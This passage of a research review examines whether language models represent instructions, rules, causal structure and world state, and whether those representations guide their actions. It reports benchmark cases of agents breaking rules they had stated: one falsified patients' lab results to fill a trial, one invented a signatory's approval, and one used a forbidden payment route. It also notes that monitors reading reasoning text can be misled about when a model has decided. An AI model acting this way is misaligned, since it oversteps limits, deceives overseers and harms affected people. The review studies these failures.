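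In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the model's reply would follow an instruction in the prompt. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but between 0.50 and 0.56 on unfamiliar kinds, and as low as 0.41 for forbidden keywords. The probes had therefore not found a general signal that a model will fail to follow an instruction. Steering along the probe's direction made the models follow instructions slightly more often, but Heo and colleagues found that this direction mainly reflected how the prompt was phrased.

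A prohibition has a measurable effect when it concerns a single word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The chance of a violation depended on P₀, the probability of the word without the prohibition:

p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

This gives 5% for a word the model would never have chosen and 45% for one it was certain to choose. Attending to the forbidden word and overlooking the words "Do not" can't be what separates failures from successes, because the model attended more to the forbidden word in 93% of successes and 90% of failures.

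Rana then patched activations from a run without the prohibition into a run with it, at the token where the model chooses its answer. When the model had obeyed, patching any of the first 18 of its 28 layers had almost no effect. Patching the second-to-last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and patching the last raised it by 0.38. The effect at the last layer is guaranteed, because replacing the final activations at that token replaces the answer. The earlier figures show that the prohibition affects the choice of word mostly in the last few layers.

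Prohibiting a word by name can also make it more likely. This happened in 27% of the failures, compared with 13% of the successes.

These results locate the effect of a prohibition on one word. An agent told not to edit the test files needs a more general representation of the rule, because it must recognise that many different commands would break it, including some that never mention a test. Rana's experiment does not show whether a model has such a representation.

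Models can also acquire a constraint through training, without being given it in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The model left out all five in 4% of dishes before training and about 90% after. But when asked what it would avoid that a traditional cook would use, it named fewer of the five than before training. Its knowledge of ordinary cooking also deteriorated. When describing a chef's version of each dish, it included at least one of the five for 93% of dishes before training, 36% after training on examples and 14% after reinforcement learning. The model seems to have learned to suppress certain words in any context, which produces the same recipes as following a rule about its own cooking.

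Agarwal also trained probes to predict which ingredients the model would leave out of a given dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better, at 87.8%. The probe's small advantage over guessing is hard to interpret, since whether a dish normally contains soy sauce could account for it. The recipes used for the probe also omitted garlic only 19% of the time, which cannot be true of a model that omits all five ingredients in 90% of dishes, so Agarwal may have probed a model that had not learned the constraint.

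### Rules that agents state and then break

Behaviour provides more evidence, but an agent can break a rule for reasons unrelated to how it represents the rule, such as lacking the facts needed to apply it. An agent told not to send files to outsiders, for example, may be unable to tell who is an outsider. In tests that withheld such facts, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that agents committed violations in 95.3% of risky cases. Adding the organisation's rules to the prompt, still without the facts, reduced this to 40.7%. The agents still could not see exactly where the rules applied, so the rules may have made them more cautious in general.

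The rule may also have disappeared from the context, since harnesses often replace earlier text in long tasks with a summary, which can omit the rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) checked when agents first broke rules such as a ban on internet access. For at least one model, the timing ruled out the summaries as an explanation for the violations.

Other agents break rules that they can recognise. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 situations where keeping a rule meant missing a target. In one, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. An agent running Minimax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.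 When the researchers later asked each model to assess its own violating runs, the models judged between 61% and 96% of them to be wrong.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can often recognise a violation, but that this ability doesn't reliably guide their actions. The later judgements show that the models can apply the rules when asked to look for misconduct, but not that they had made the same judgement while working.

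Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Unfinished-Bench* because they examined what the agents wrote before acting. They built 97 workplace tasks that no agent could finish without breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still lacked a signature, so the right response was to stop and report. In one version the rule appeared only in an internal document, and in another the user stated it in the request. In some runs the agent also faced pressure to continue, from an instruction to finish the task and up to six automatic reminders.

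The following violation rates are averages over 12 open models.

| Source of the rule | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. When agents under pressure violated document rules, the rule had already appeared on their screen in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. The sample included only tasks where the same model had kept the rule without pressure, so the proportion may differ for violations in general. These agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule.

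The table also shows that the same models usually followed the same rule when the user stated it. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for instructions over rules found in the environment. Part of the difference may simply be that the user's version also says which items the rule covers, while an agent given the document version has to work that out from the rule and what its tools show. An agent could copy out the rule and still miss that it applied to the payment in question.

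In some runs that explanation is hard to believe. Gemma 4 12B stopped twice because a payment needed another signature. After the second reminder, it noted that an alternative payment route was meant only for payments a bank had returned, but used it anyway. Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a financial return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. It added a note falsely saying that the finance chief had approved the return by email, then submitted it. It had little reason to invent an approval unless it had registered that the step required one.

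## Reasoning about cause and effect

An agent can follow a rule about which steps come first without having worked out why, because manuals and documentation often state such rules. Similarly, when a language model answers a causal question by saying that altitude affects temperature, it may have inferred this from evidence or may be repeating a common statement. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers use questions about invented things or questions where the evidence contradicts common knowledge.

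### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models recite causal facts instead of inferring them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Observations of a system do not by themselves determine what an intervention on it would do. Some causal assumption has to come from elsewhere.
2. A language model learns from recorded text, not by measuring or manipulating the systems that the text describes.
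3. Text also contains the results of other people's causal inferences. An encyclopedia may state outright that air gets colder with altitude.
4. A model that predicts such text well will therefore often answer causal questions correctly without inferring anything.

One conjecture is that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, the relevant fact appeared in its training data and giving that answer reduced its training error.

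One of their examples shows how a stated fact can replace an experiment. Suppose half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half have many Nobel laureates. Poor countries do neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, but if someone made a randomly chosen country eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would still be one in four. As with rain and wet paths, records alone can't show this. A sentence saying that wealth causes both can, and a model can learn that sentence like any other.

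The conjecture has not been proved, although its first step is a theorem. According to Zečević and colleagues, a proof would have to identify the source of the causal facts in the training data, show that repeating them minimises training error, and show that models do repeat them. They consider the first two nearly infeasible and tested only the third. In one test, the prompt stated a chain such as "A causes B" and "B causes C", then asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly, fewer than the 15 it would have got right by always answering yes. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, although an earlier version of the test may have been in its training data.

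GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Training text is unlikely to have stated those facts, so the conjecture as worded doesn't explain this result. Even if the model learned from text that X causes Z whenever X causes Y and Y causes Z, applying that pattern to new premises is a simple kind of inference. The conjecture is more convincing as a warning that a correct answer about a familiar fact is not evidence of inference.

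### Learning to experiment from records

Another reply is that some of the records models learn from describe experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a system can learn from such records how to experiment, and then discover new causal facts through its own interventions.

A transformer was trained to imitate an expert acting on simulated systems of five linked variables, A to E. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the intervention that would maximise a particular variable. D never affected E in the training systems, even indirectly, but was the main route of influence on E in the test systems. The transformer experimented, detected the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than four simpler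 strategies did, including repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and relying on correlations.

In a version of the task with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination of variables had not appeared in its training. Lampinen and colleagues also report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt contained worked examples with explanations.

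These results are consistent with the theorem behind the parrots argument. The learner was passive during training, but the records contained the expert's interventions, and the learner could intervene during the test. Ordinary text also contains many records of interventions, such as laboratory reports and accounts of attempted software repairs. Training on text could therefore teach a model how to discover facts that aren't in any text. A particular language model may not have learned this, however, and Chinchilla had examples of the strategy in its prompt.

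### Questions that contradict common sense

CLadder is a benchmark of yes-or-no causal questions about short scenarios. Some scenarios contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, so a model has to follow the scenario to answer correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tests eight models on 80 such questions: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B.

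The models answered correctly between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time, counting whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable as the next token as the answer. A linear probe reached at least 96.9% accuracy for every model, even though it was trained only on questions that agree with common sense. A ninth model, from DeepSeek, showed the same gap.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but revert to common sense in their stated answers. The claim about stated answers doesn't fit the numbers well. A model that always followed common sense would be wrong on nearly all the questions where common sense conflicts with the evidence, rather than on half of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored only 53.7% on questions where common sense gives the right answer, so its stated answers were close to guessing on both kinds of question.

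### What the probe reads

The first half is also doubtful, because the 96.9% came from the smallest model, and a model with 0.5 billion parameters is unlikely to work out almost every counterintuitive causal answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the commonsense questions reached 98.8% at layer 4 of 28. A property that a probe can read this easily at such an early layer may be a feature of the wording.

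Ding and Zhang asked about each pair in both directions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking, and the labels in effect required the probe to tell these questions apart. It might do so by detecting whether the question names the two things in the same order as the scenario. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. The probe's score of 96.9% is impossible on 80 prompts, but it equals 155 out of 160, the number of prompts when each question appears in both directions. The spoken scores cover only 80 prompts, so the two sets of scores probably come from different tests.

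The random-label control gave both directions of a question the same label, so it couldn't detect this shortcut. A stricter test used six kinds of scenario, with 24 items each, to separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe classified every item correctly, which is better evidence that the activations carry causal structure. But the model's stated answers were also all correct, so these items show no gap between the probe's results and the model's answers. When Ding and Zhang left two similar kinds of scenario out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the stated answers were still all correct. Probes trained on one phrasing of the CLadder questions and tested on another averaged 67.2% accuracy.

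The experiments that changed activations don't settle the matter either. In the first, Ding and Zhang erased the direction along which the activations for a question and its reversal differed most, at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. This reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two versions by 96.3%, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. The output therefore depends on that direction, but a method designed to erase everything a linear probe could read about the label reduced the difference by only 21.6%. Most of the effect seems to come from something else encoded in that direction.

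Pushing the activations along the same direction changed spoken accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance with 80 questions.

Ding and Zhang then took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a commonsense question that it had answered correctly. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for activations from a random question. But layer 27 is the last layer, where a patch replaces the model's answer, as in Rana's experiment. On a yes-or-no question, this corrects a wrong answer whenever the imported answer is the opposite. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that the model had encoded the right answer to the original question.

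Qwen2.5-7B answered the plain yes-or-no question correctly 26.3% of the time, but was correct 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and the reverse arrow. This shows that one question format can badly understate what a model can do. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the scenario, because common sense also favours an arrow from smoking to cancer over one from cancer to smoking, even if the scenario reverses the effect.

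### Training on an invented world

Researchers can avoid the problem of familiar facts by inventing a world and controlling all the text they give a model about it. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* generates a causal graph with a logical rule for each variable, turns its behaviour into text, and fine-tunes language models on that text. It then tests the models on simple predictions and on questions about associations and interventions.

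The models learned individual mechanisms and adapted to changes in how often events occurred if their training included some examples of the new conditions. They had difficulty combining mechanisms into new causal chains, handling scenarios with a new structure, and applying knowledge from one kind of task to another. The study concludes that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model of the world.

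GPT-4, by contrast, combined links easily in the chain test, but the prompt stated every link. In the synthetic world, the fine-tuned models had to recall the links from training before combining them, so their failure may be one of recall as much as of causal reasoning. An agent that reads its manual during a task is more like GPT-4 in the chain test than like the fine-tuned models.

### Writing rules that survive new interventions

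A yes-or-no answer reveals little about the causal model behind it. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) instead requires language models to write a complete causal model that a program can run. Each of the 1,300 problems shows how a set of on-off variables behaved under several interventions, and the language model must write a logical rule for each variable that depends on others. The program then applies those rules to the interventions shown and to new ones.

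Suppose Y is on when R is off and goes off when someone switches R on. The rule "Y = not R" reproduces both cases, while "Y = R" reproduces neither. Any rule that behaves correctly counts, however the model writes it.

In some problems the prompt gives the causal order of the variables, and in others the model has to work it out. The table gives the share of problems in which a system's rules reproduced all the data shown, and the share in which they also correctly predicted the result of every new intervention.

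| System | Order given: data shown | Order given: new interventions too | Order hidden: data shown | Order hidden: new interventions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 34.4% | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 29.2% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 26.0% | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Symbolic search program | 98.0% | 59.6% | 90.0% | 53.6% |

The search program usually found rules that fit the data, but those rules often failed on new interventions. Several sets of rules must therefore often have fit the same data, so a wrong prediction is not always a mistake in reasoning. Failing to fit the data shown is a clearer mistake, because a correct set of rules always exists. Hiding the order hurt Claude and Gemini much more than GPT-5.4, though the two sets of problems only partly overlap.

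The models often had most of the structure right. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.891 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented links, but it had every link right in only 28% of problems. One wrong link can make the predictions wrong. Batzoglou also didn't let the models use tools or revise their answers. As with the hidden automata, a model that could write and run a search program might do far better.

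### Any one or all together

In ReplaySCM, someone else has chosen the interventions, but an agent in a new environment has to choose its own. Psychologists have long used a "blicket detector" to study how children do this. The detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Depending on the rule, either any one blicket is enough or all the blickets must be on the machine together.

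GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The agent could add or remove one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. With eight objects there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses, since each object may or may not be a blicket and either rule may apply. A program that always chose the most informative test solved every game, in similar numbers of steps under both rules. The language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse under the rule that required all the blickets to be present, especially with eight objects.

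In one example, objects 5 and 7 were the blickets, and the light came on only when both were on the machine. In the record, objects 1 to 7 were added to the machine one by one. The light came on only when object 7 was added, and it went off when object 7 was removed. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly concluded that object 7 was the only blicket. The same evidence would appear if object 7 worked only together with one of the others. Testing object 7 alone would have shown that it couldn't turn on the light by itself.

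To separate poor testing from poor inference, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the results of the ideal program's tests. Every model improved under the "all together" rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 became nearly perfect. GPT-4o still did worse under that rule than under the "any one" rule. Its errors therefore came from both the tests it chose and the conclusions it drew from them.

Human adults are also biased towards the "any one" rule. In one comparison, people and models first saw evidence that the machine needed several blickets at once. They then saw tests of new objects in which A did nothing alone, A and C together turned on the light, and nobody tried C alone. Given the earlier evidence, A is probably a blicket. Four-year-olds tended to draw this conclusion, while adults and most of the models did not.

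GX-Chen and colleagues speculate that models absorb the bias from human text. But training on human text evidently does not pass on every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than 20 models on a different set of causal judgements and found that most did not share the typical human errors. For example, when either of two causes could explain an effect, learning that one was present should make the other seem less likely. People tend to adjust too little, but most of the models did not.

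GX-Chen and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model wrote many different hypotheses as short Python functions, treated them as equally likely, and chose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the difference between the two rules disappeared. This suggests that the model could reason about the "all together" rule but seldom considered it unprompted.

Newer models need less help. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a four-object version in which they had to identify both the blickets and the rule. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 games under the "all together" rule and all 24 under the "any one" rule, while DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 8 and 24, respectively. Among adults who chose their own tests, 67% succeeded under the "all together" rule and 94% under the "any one" rule. GPT-5 did better than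 the average adult, although the best adults needed fewer tests.

### Choosing experiments in larger systems

With four objects, an agent can try every combination, but in larger systems it has to decide which experiments are worth running. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2026 on two kinds of problem. In the first, the agent collects data and then answers a stated causal question or makes a stated decision. In the second, it has to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with no indication of what to test.

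The first kind shows that current models can use evidence instead of relying on what is usually true. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49% on the main questions when it had to guess without data, and between 83% and 94%, depending on the harness, when it could collect data. The guessing score comes from a larger set of questions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The repair problems were much harder. Each had about 25 controls, and the agent could run 15 experiments. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so general knowledge of greenhouses helped little. A repair counted only if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent's account of the causes was largely correct. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

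The models ranked differently on simple questions that specified the comparison to make, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% and GPT-6 Astra 62%. The harness may explain some of this difference, since GPT-6 Astra's score on the main questions ranged from 41% to 77% across three harnesses. Either way, how well a model answered causal questions poorly predicted how well it investigated a system.

Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so the main difficulty was finding one. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. When a system had two independent causes of failure, GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 6% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 2% and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Fixing only one cause recovers just part of the loss, so an agent that tests one control at a time never sees a full recovery.

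Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Causal Discovery Bench* that agents' main weakness is choosing experiments. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A also changes the outcome, so an agent must hold B fixed to learn that A is not a direct cause. One model found the correct structure in 14 of 15 systems when given data from experiments with such controls, but in 9 when given the same amount of data from poorly controlled experiments.

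On their own, agents rarely ran controlled experiments. In systems with linear effects, they did so only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of runs. Across 13 models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the classified errors in these systems to experimental design and the rest to later steps. The method favours that result, because an agent that never tests a variable properly cannot misread the evidence about it.

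They also found that in 80% of linear runs with stored observations, the agent already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never made the calculation that would have done so. Basic statistical tools substantially improved the results of several model families, which suggests that some agents needed help with the arithmetic as much as with the experiments.

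## When represented information does not govern the action

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, agents often had enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the calculation. Similarly, a probe or a direct question can recover a fact from a model even when the agent does not use that fact to choose its action.

Okcu and colleagues distinguish three causes of a bad action: a wrong picture of the state, a preference for the wrong outcome, and a failure to act on the right picture and preferences. An agent with the wrong preference might push against the locked door because it values being near the goal more than having the key.

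### Splitting regret in two

To tell these causes apart, researchers need an estimate of what the agent believes about the state and of how much it values each outcome. Let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. If the agent chooses aₜ, its expected regret is

Δ = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, aₜ)],

where E averages over the states the agent considers possible. This compares the agent's choice with the choices of someone who learns the true state first. Okcu and colleagues split the regret into two parts, Δ = R + I:

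R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, aₜ)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)].

R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its belief. I is the value of perfect state information, which is what the agent would still lose if it chose that action, because it doesn't know the state.

Suppose an agent gives one state a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3.

| Action | Value in state 1 (0.7) | Value in state 2 (0.3) | Expected value |
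|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Best action in each state | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

If the agent chooses b, its expected regret is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. Of this, 0.1 is R, because a was only slightly better than b given the same belief, and the other 0.6 is I. Choosing a would have reduced R to zero but left I unchanged.

### The gap before and after reasoning

Okcu and colleagues applied this method to 3,194 decisions from 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b on their 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. They also made the model choose a move from each prompt without reasoning. Probes used the last three tokens of either the prompt or the reasoning text to estimate the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open.

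The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's values from its moves. They assumed that each state's value depends on the model's activations and that the agent is more likely to make moves that lead to higher-value states. They then chose the values that made the agent's actual moves most probable.

| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | States new to the probes, before | States new to the probes, after |
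|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The gap fell after reasoning, but the decoded state became less precise. On new states, the most likely decoded position was within one step of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and to 88.6% for the door. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its representation of the state more precise.

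However, a less precise belief can reduce R by itself. In the example above, an agent that is certain of state 1 and chooses b has an R of 1. If its belief becomes 0.7 and 0.3 and it still chooses b, R falls to 0.1, although the choice is no better. The observed fall in R may therefore come partly from the loss of precision. Total regret on new states barely changed.

The inferred values are also rough. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of R may therefore reflect errors in the estimated values. The method treats a consistent mistake as a preference. If an agent always pushed against the door, the method would infer that the agent valued staying where it was. The method therefore can't cleanly separate a wrong preference from a failure to act on the right one.

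Other evidence that reasoning narrows such gaps comes from tasks that always require a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two kinds of mismatch. In the first, a model correctly judged that it needed a tool but didn't call it properly. In the second, it misjudged the need but called the tool properly. For Qwen3-235B, the first kind was more common than the second by 42.6 percentage points without reasoning and by only 2.0 with it. The smaller difference doesn't mean that mismatches were rare, because both kinds could have been common at similar rates.

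### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings, in calls separate from the ones in which it chose its moves. They examined three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, and in all three the model correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

These cases show that the model could work out that the way was blocked, but not that it had done so when it chose the move. Asking about a particular cell directs the model to check that cell, which it may never have done while planning. In 15 other states, the model's reports about neighbouring walls were always correct, while probes on the activations from its original decisions were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction.

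### Good beliefs and poor choices in other tasks

Games with a hidden opponent strategy offer a cleaner test, because researchers can calculate the payoff from acting on a belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) gave models the payoffs of a two-action game and a record of the opponent's moves, and required them to reply with only the letter of their choice. A linear probe estimated how often the opponent played each action, and the researchers calculated the best response to that estimate. That response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

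The size of the loss is more informative than the 95%, because even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would earn slightly less than one that always chose it. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34.4% of the gap between random play and the best possible play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

The decoded belief was little more than a tally of the opponent's moves. A simple predictor that used only the record in the prompt did almost as well as the probe. The models therefore had easy access to the information but did not reliably use it to make the better choice.

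Part of the reason was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was better. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' choices, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini largely closed the gap in games with two actions, but it returned in games with three.

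Stronger agents have a similar problem in longer tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems such as port congestion affected supply and demand, and each week the agent had to write down what it thought was happening. On the scoring scale, 0 matched a simple ordering rule that ignored every warning sign, and 1 matched a program that received the same weekly data as the agent and calculated the probability of each problem.

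Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Yet their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the warnings. These two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they correctly identified a problem. They seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth.

However, an agent may correctly identify a problem, such as a congested port, and still misjudge how long it will last. The program had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the agents had only a description in words. Some of the shortfall may therefore still come from wrong beliefs about the state. Even an agent with correct beliefs may miscalculate how much to order.

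### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues tested when gpt-oss-20b decides on a move by cutting off its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it choose immediately. They define the commitment point as the point after which the preferred move never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning text. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter.

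In the 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a clear conclusion, the model's preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before the conclusion appeared. Someone monitoring the agent by reading its reasoning would usually have seen it apparently still deliberating after it had settled on a move.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the same model settled on its answers to mathematics, science and logic problems between 43% and 68% of the way through its reasoning. Its confidence rose abruptly on these problems, with the most influential sentence typically raising it 4.6 times as much as the next. On the grid, confidence grew gradually, and the preferred move changed six times on average before commitment. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model can favour one of four moves from the start but can hardly favour a numerical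 answer before calculating it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could decode the final answer long before the text revealed it, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall. On hard questions with several steps, more of the reasoning seemed to help produce the answer.

Reasoning after the commitment point has less effect on the answer. When Scalena and colleagues changed 20% of the numbers after that point, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. In the second test, they also removed everything after the commitment point, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the errors.

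Okcu and colleagues found little sign that the model settled on a move because it had corrected a mistaken belief. At many points in the model's reasoning, they asked it six questions about the state. Its accuracy was 82.8% before it settled on a move and 83.0% after. An answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move. But the questions covered only the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. A model could realise that a corridor was a dead end and change its move without changing any of these answers.

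### Changing the reasoning text

To test whether the reasoning text influences the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model then had to choose immediately. It gave the move from the second decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they used, and the move from the first decision 0.13 to 0.17.

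The effect was already this strong with only the first tenth of the reasoning. This is surprising because the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only about 0.35 that early in its own reasoning. The transplanted texts may have come from decisions that were unusually clear from the start.

Adding a single sentence often changed the model's preferred move. The sentence said that the model had looked at the grid again and that its second choice was correct. When the probability of the move it eventually made was below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested move. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

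These results show that the text can override the grid in the prompt. The model had to answer immediately, so it may have copied the last move it read without evaluating the new sentence. Letting it continue reasoning would show whether it checked the suggestion against the grid.

### Changing the decisive fact in the prompt

In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) defines an agent as having causal state binding if its action changes when the decisive information it receives changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. In the test, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. The test's designer sets the correct action in advance and keeps the answer key out of the prompt.

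Jia tested Mistral 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 20 kinds of task with three agent designs. Replacing the decisive information with information from a different event reduced accuracy by an average of 89.5 percentage points. In a stricter test with the largest Qwen model, removing only the decisive field reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. A model that merely favoured common actions would have kept much of its accuracy, so this is good evidence that these models relied on the field.

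However, the field can contain the action itself. In another test, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max were correct every time when they saw only the decisive field, but Jia acknowledges that this field included the code for the action, so they could have scored perfectly by copying it. When the field came from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini still followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53.3%. Evidently, they often failed to check whether the information applied to the current event.

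A more realistic test used 300 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in real software. Six models had to name the files that needed changing. A model succeeded if its first three guesses included a file from the reference solution and it made no serious error, such as naming a file that didn't exist. Jia first predicted success from facts such as the model's identity, its stated confidence and the consistency of its answers. Adding a score for causal state binding raised the AUROC of these predictions from 0.873 to 0.935.

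The binding score is therefore a useful warning sign of unreliable answers. But using information from the wrong problem counted as a serious error in the test, so the score and the outcome may partly measure the same thing. The score also drew on extra runs with altered prompts, which could have revealed how difficult each problem was. Finding the right file is also only the first step of a repair.

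All these experiments changed prompts, so "causal" here refers to the effect of information in the prompt on the action. The experiments don't identify anything inside the model that produces this effect.

### Changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also directly edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. A non-linear probe predicted from these activations how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning.

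They then added a direction associated with a particular move, and the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal size. Copying a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing all the activations in the 12-token window at one layer produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

The probe measured how settled the choice was, but the edits were meant to change which move the model chose. A model could store these two things differently, so the experiment does not quite test what the probe found. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the action, and note that the model might still use the information.

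### Why the edits may have failed

The simplest explanation is that the model could reread the rest of the reasoning text. The median complete text was 1,480 tokens long, so editing 12 tokens usually left a long description of the grid and the possible moves. The earlier patching experiments on grids and tool calls had the same weakness.

An inserted sentence is also a much larger intervention than a steering direction. It creates new activations at every layer for each of its tokens, and these are consistent with one another because the model computed them itself. The sentence's stronger effect therefore doesn't mean that information has to be in the text to influence the action. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), activations copied from a model's reasoning about arithmetic problems into new runs could lead to correct solutions that the written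 reasoning did not fully express.

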